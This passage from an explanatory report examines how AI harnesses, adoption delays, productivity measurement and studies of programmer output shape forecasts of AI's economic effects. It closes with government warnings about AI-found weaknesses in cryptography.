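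Their argument is partly about cost. They imagine a model that solves 30% of programming contest problems, and suppose that tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%. A system that generates many programs and tests each one might reach 80% with the existing model. They also point to driverless cars, which combine several specialized components. If they are right, forecasts based only on how fast models improve will miss abilities that come from connecting an existing model to better software. Epoch AI saw this with the open mathematics problem that three more models solved once they had suitable supporting software.

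The main reply is that better models do on their own what earlier ones needed a harness to do. In 2022 researchers found that language models did better when prompted to write out their reasoning, and two years later OpenAI had trained o1 to do this. The ARC-AGI-3 paper predicts that other good ideas will also move from outside researchers to the companies' own software and then into their models. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, takes a similar view and suggests watching compound systems for early signs of what future models will do.

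The inference study gives this reply some support. On all five tests, newer models tended to gain less from splitting their tokens among ten attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, presumably because they had become better at detecting and correcting their own mistakes.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 support both sides. Replacing Sol with Astra in the same harness raised the score by 55 points, a gain the harness can't explain. But a better harness then added at least 36 points to Astra's score, so the harness still mattered with the stronger model. Keeping a model's reasoning available to it is hard to credit to either side, because the harness does it but OpenAI trains the model to rely on it.

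Models will probably keep absorbing general methods such as planning, taking notes and checking their own work, but some of what a harness supplies has to come from outside the model. Training can't give a model the result of a blood test that a patient had this morning. However good a model becomes at writing proofs, its confidence in a proof is no substitute for checking it in Lean. Forecasters can therefore concentrate on models when predicting performance on self-contained puzzles, especially several years ahead, but to predict useful work they also have to consider what the model will be connected to.

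Forecasters of either kind should name the harness they assume. In July 2026, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, Alberto remarked that if the trend on the chart continued, models would saturate the test by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Astra had saturated it in one harness but was 37 points short in the other.

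## From better models to economic output

The right software can let a model do work it can't do alone, but a country becomes more productive only if firms, households and public bodies change how they work. Economists have documented long delays in making such changes with earlier technologies, especially electricity. By late 2026 programmers were using AI to write far more code and the companies selling AI were growing very fast, but there was little sign of a gain in national productivity.

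### Electric motors in American factories

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David pointed out that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and did not supply half until about 1920. Manufacturing productivity then began to grow much faster, and David attributed roughly half the acceleration to the spread of motors.

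In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. The first owners to buy electricity usually replaced the engine with one big motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The large savings came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on one floor of a lighter building, and switch off idle ones. But this often required a new factory, and owners whose old factories still made money had little reason to tear them down.

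David was responding to the economist Robert Solow, who remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, with computers as a major cause, but it slowed again about ten years later.

AI can reach people faster than electric motors did, because people can open a chatbot without building anything. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts population-level adoption of generative AI at close to 53% within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But an office that uses a chatbot to polish its emails, like a factory that fitted one electric motor to its old shaft, has saved some time without changing how its work is organized.

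### Invention, application and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for a slow economic effect in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, such as a better language model, from the applications developers build with them, such as a program that drafts contracts. Individuals and firms then have to adopt the applications, and diffusion through the whole economy also requires changes in organizations, skills and law. Benchmarks mostly measure the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to take decades, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

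One of their examples is a program from the American company Epic that warns hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported good accuracy, but independent researchers found the program missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its warnings came when a doctor already suspected an infection.

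They also point out that the number of people who use generative AI is a poor guide to how much they use it. About 40% of American adults had used it by August 2024, but by one estimate people used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The main objection is that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can help with its own adoption. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's databases and draft the new instructions for staff. This should shorten delays caused by a shortage of programmers or consultants. It helps much less with obstacles such as the approval rules and insurance policies that keep radiologists in charge of scans, because regulators and insurers want evidence from real use, which takes time to collect.

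### The productivity J-curve

Reorganization can also make productivity look worse before it looks better. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year. Their firm assigns ten of them to redesign the work around a new technology, and output falls to 90. Official statistics show a 10% fall in productivity, because they mostly don't count new procedures and better-trained staff as output. When the redesign is finished, the ten return to production and output rises to 115. Measured productivity rises by 28%, although the firm is only 15% more productive than when it started.

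Measured productivity dips and then climbs, forming a rough J on a graph. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described the effect in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). They estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% above the official level if statisticians had counted the hidden investments that went with computers and software.

The J-curve is an incomplete defense of AI because a useless technology also produces the dip. In the first year, a firm that has wasted ten workers' time looks the same as one that has used it well. Anyone who explains disappointing figures this way should therefore say when productivity will start to rise. Brynjolfsson came close to doing so when he bet the economist Robert Gordon, who is skeptical about new technology, that American productivity growth would average more than 1.8% a year from the beginning of 2020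 to the end of 2029. The figures will clearly settle the bet, although productivity can also rise for reasons other than AI.

### One company's attempt to double its output

Software gives the best evidence on how much output rises when tools improve, because programmers' systems record every change they make. In earlier studies, AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster at isolated tasks in controlled experiments, but made experienced open-source developers 19% slower in a trial.

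*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer asked for output to double within a year. In June 2025 he chose to measure output by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the project has accepted) per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

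AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues estimated its effect by comparing the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a 46% increase. Only about 12 percentage points of this came at once, and the rest built up as developers used the tools more. Two stricter methods, which compare each developer only with people who had not yet started, give increases of 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods probably understate the effect, because they assume the company's steep rise in output in early 2026 would have happened without AI.

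The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the number of pull requests doesn't measure the value of the added code. The company was also an unusually favorable place for AI, with no limit on how much developers could use the tools, so other firms would probably see smaller gains.

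The gain also varied with the age of the code. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, the comparison with the old factories is fair, and many banks, hospitals and government offices depend on software written long before 2022.

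Keeping up with code review became harder. The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The company filled the gap largely with automated review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise. That is reassuring about sudden failures, but problems such as code that nobody understands may take years to appear.

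### From code to software that people use

A simple calculation shows why faster coding may do little for a whole project. Suppose coding takes 20% of the time, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with customers. If AI makes coding ten times faster and changes nothing else, the project takes 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 0.82 of the original time. The whole speeds up by a factor of

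1/0.82 = 1.22

Coding now takes only about 2% of the project's time, so making it another ten times faster would speed up the project by about 2% more. A firm in this position could buy a much better model and see little change in how much the firm produces, even though model capabilities had not plateaued.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found this pattern in data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The study matched developers who had started using AI with similar ones who hadn't. Tools that complete the line a programmer is typing raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer raised the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone raised it to 180%. The figures below, from the paper's summary and from MIT Sloan, Demirer's business school, show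 that the gain shrank at each later stage.

| Stage | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |
| Total use of apps in four app stores | None found |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by how poorly AI replaces the people in the rest of the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. It would be zero for car bodies and wheels, since a fifth wheel is no help to a factory that is short of bodies, and it is above one for inputs that can largely replace each other. If AI effort A and human effort H start out equally important, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

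output = (½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

With both at 1, output is 1. Raising A to 2.8, an increase of 180%, raises output to only 1.24. Unless H also grew, even unlimited A would raise output to no more than 1.26. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, but the 24% increase in output is not far from the 30% increase in releases.

The lack of a rise in app use is harder to interpret. People have limited time to spend on their phones, so a better app may take users from a worse one. A program that a shop owner builds to manage her own stock never appears in an app store. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) finds signs of more software elsewhere. After coding agents arrived in February 2025, growth in new packages jumped to 23% on PyPI and 123% on crates.io, public collections of reusable Python and Rust code. In September 2026 a search found 16.46 million public commits credited to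 an AI tool, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. The paper warns that these figures don't establish how much usable software resulted, or that agents caused the increase.

The share of code that AI writes is an even worse guide to output. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) uses a program trained to recognize AI-written code to estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. It estimates that this increased code contributions by only 3.6%. Both figures can be true because programmers would have written most of those functions themselves.

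### Adoption and profits

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of surveyed organizations used AI in 2025, citing a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. The US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses of every size, found that 18% used AI at the end of 2025 and 22% about eight months later. McKinsey's respondents work disproportionately for large companies, and a company counts as using AI if just one department does. The Census figure counts a plumber with two employees the same as Walmart. It is therefore the better guide to how many firms use AI, but it understates the share of workers whose employers use it.

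Use is also often shallow. In almost every business function, fewer than 10% of the organizations in the AI Index survey had deployed AI agents. In McKinsey's later survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of all respondents reported any effect on operating profit, about the same share as the year before.

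The flat profit figure has at least three possible explanations. The agents may be too new to have raised profits, as the J-curve would predict. They may not work well enough. Or they may work, but competition may force firms to pass the savings on to customers. If every accounting firm can prepare a tax return in half the time, competition will push down the price, and society will be better off without any firm making more money. McKinsey's survey can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is better evidence about who benefits than about whether AI raises output.

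Studies of particular tasks give clearer results. Stanford HAI cites studies in which AI raised output by 50% in marketing, 26% in software development and 14% to 15% in customer support. In all these jobs, an employer can easily count what each worker produces. The gains were smaller where the work required deeper reasoning. A 15% gain in a department that accounts for a tenth of a firm's costs saves the firm a little over 1% of its total costs.

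### Fewer jobs for young programmers

The number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who study the payroll records of millions of workers, found a similar pattern across the jobs most exposed to AI. In their August 2026 update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread loss of jobs.

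AI is not the only possible cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped recruiting. That would hurt young programmers most, since they are looking for a first job. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors dealt with part of this problem by comparing workers within the same firm, so that a bad year for the whole firm would not count as an effect of AI, and they still found a gap. Some firms may also be cutting junior posts because of what they expect AI to do. In the AI Index survey, a third of organizations expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, although large-scale job losses had not appeared in overall employment data.

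Cutting junior software jobs could worsen the shortage of people to review code. One study found this shortage, and also found no significant difference in AI's benefit between junior and senior engineers. Programmers usually learn to review code by first writing it, so a company that hires no beginners in 2026 will have fewer experienced reviewers in 2032.

### Is AI paying its way?

"AI is not yet paying its way," the AI100 panel wrote in November 2026. Constantin reports that the panel concluded this because AI's economic impact does not show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. The panel also worried about how much depends on AI paying off later. Investment in data centers and chips has passed that of earlier booms, and the chipmaker Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of the American stock market's gains in 2025.

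AI companies' revenue is evidence on the other side. Reuters reported in August, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That is about $16 billion a quarter, compared with the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If both figures are right, its revenue more than covered that spending, though the company also has salaries and other costs. Revenue compares less favorably with spending across the industry as a whole. Companies invested $582 billion in AI in 2025, although $214 billion of that went on mergers and acquisitions, which mostly change who owns existing businesses.

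Revenue also doesn't measure whether customers gained. A law firm that pays $1 million for an AI service is $1 million poorer until the service saves time or attracts clients. Renewing the contract is decent evidence that the firm expects a benefit, but firms also buy things because their competitors have them.

Households may be gaining more than firms. Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it. If you would need $30 to give up a free chatbot for a month, your surplus is $30 a month. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI's consumer surplus in the United States reached $172 billion a year by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier. That equals around 0.6% of American GDP, but GDP mostly excludes it because most of the tools are free or nearly free. Such estimates are rough, since people are not used to putting a price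 on things they get for free. Still, the panel's statement is more convincing about firms and investors than about users.

### Acemoglu's estimate for ten years

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add to American productivity within ten years. He used a standard result in economics: if a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity rises by approximately the share of the economy those tasks represent, multiplied by the saving on them. He had four inputs:

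- AI could affect 19.9% of work, weighted by what employers pay for it. The figure comes from ratings of tasks that researchers made soon after GPT-4 appeared.
- It would be profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years. This comes from a study of computer vision, which compared the cost of building a system with the wages it would save.
- On those tasks, AI would save 27% of labor costs, the average from experiments on professional writing and customer support.
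- Labor makes up about 53.5% of the cost of the tasks, and the rest goes on equipment and other capital.

Multiplying them gives

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

or 0.66% over the whole decade, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered this to 0.53%, because he expected AI to do worse on tasks that have no clear measure of success. With the extra investment that AI would bring, he expected GDP to rise by roughly 1% to 1.6% in total.

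The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into the same formula later in 2024. Their median was ten times as high, at 0.68 percentage points a year, with a range from 0.07 to 1.24. In 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for ten years after widespread adoption, or about 16% in total.

The table's middle column shows one set of inputs that gives Aghion and Bunel's median. The last column roughly illustrates what Acemoglu might get with the evidence of late 2026.

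| Input | Acemoglu | Higher inputs | Illustration for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% | 40% |
| Part of it where AI pays within ten years | 23% | 50% | 50% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% | 27% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 53.5% |
| Gain in productivity over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 2.9% |

The first two inputs now look too low. The researchers who rated tasks in 2023 were thinking of a chatbot, and agents can now finish some tasks that take a person a week. The computer vision study assumed that a firm would pay for a separate system for each task, but one language model can do thousands of tasks. The price of a given level of ability has also fallen steeply. Nobody has measured the new values, so 40% and 50% are guesses.

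Acemoglu's 27% cost saving has held up, even though it came from much weaker tools and other occupations. A programmer whose output rises by a factor of 1.46 needs 1 − 1/1.46, or 32%, less time for each piece of work. If we count releases instead, the factor is 1.3 and the saving is 23%. Most of the disagreement between low and high forecasts is therefore about how widely firms will use AI.

Official statistics can't yet show which of these estimates is right. An effect of 0.07 percentage points a year is far too small to see in national data, and even the illustration's 0.3 points would be hard to detect. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put annualized productivity growth at 4.1% for the second quarter of 2025 and 4.9% for the third, compared with an average of about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. But two strong quarters are weak evidence, because the quarterly figure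 often moves by several points. Goldman Sachs' 1.5 points would be visible if they lasted for several years. The lack of such a sustained rise so far counts only slightly against the forecast, because the period it covers starts when AI is widely adopted.

All these forecasts assume that AI will only do existing tasks more cheaply, and they could be badly wrong if it does more. The formula leaves out discoveries and products that would not exist without AI. Acemoglu acknowledged these but did not expect them to matter much within ten years. Economists who expect explosive growth, with the world economy expanding by 30% or more a year, assume AI that can do nearly all human work, including research. Software developers' output in 2026 is weak evidence against their forecasts, which concern systems that don't exist yet.

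### Effects that do not wait for adoption

Some of AI's effects require only one or a few users. The AI 2027 scenario is about research inside a few AI companies that immediately adopt their own models, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would hardly delay it. A scientific discovery made by an AI system can also matter to people who have never used that system.

Governments have made public statements about cryptography, for example, which is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement about AI. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), the agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use",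 and that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

The statement did not name the systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and expected criminals and hostile states to gain access to similar AI capabilities.

In a separate notice, the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods are designed to resist quantum computers, experimental machines that could one day break much of today's encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the agency as calling the discoveries, alongside advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". In its guidance, the NSA lists several widely used cryptographic methods for operators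 to find and remove, but does not say that anyone has broken or weakened them.

A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical result on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the post-quantum methods. The company said the result had no practical effect on today's security systems but lowered long-term confidence in some of these structures. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the government's warning was about something else (the story appears in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). Outsiders therefore can't judge how serious the undisclosed discoveries are.

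Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reacted more calmly. It repeated its advice that organizations with valuable data or critical systems should complete their most urgent changes by the start of 2031, and recommended "a measured approach" for most other organizations.

If an AI system found a practical way to break a common form of encryption, everyone who relied on that encryption would be exposed, whether or not they used AI. Its replacement would spread as slowly as any other technology. An executive order of June 2026 gives American agencies until 2030 and 2031 to protect their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and new encryption cannot protect messages they have already copied. Slow adoption limits the economic gains from AI, but in this case it would increase the harm.
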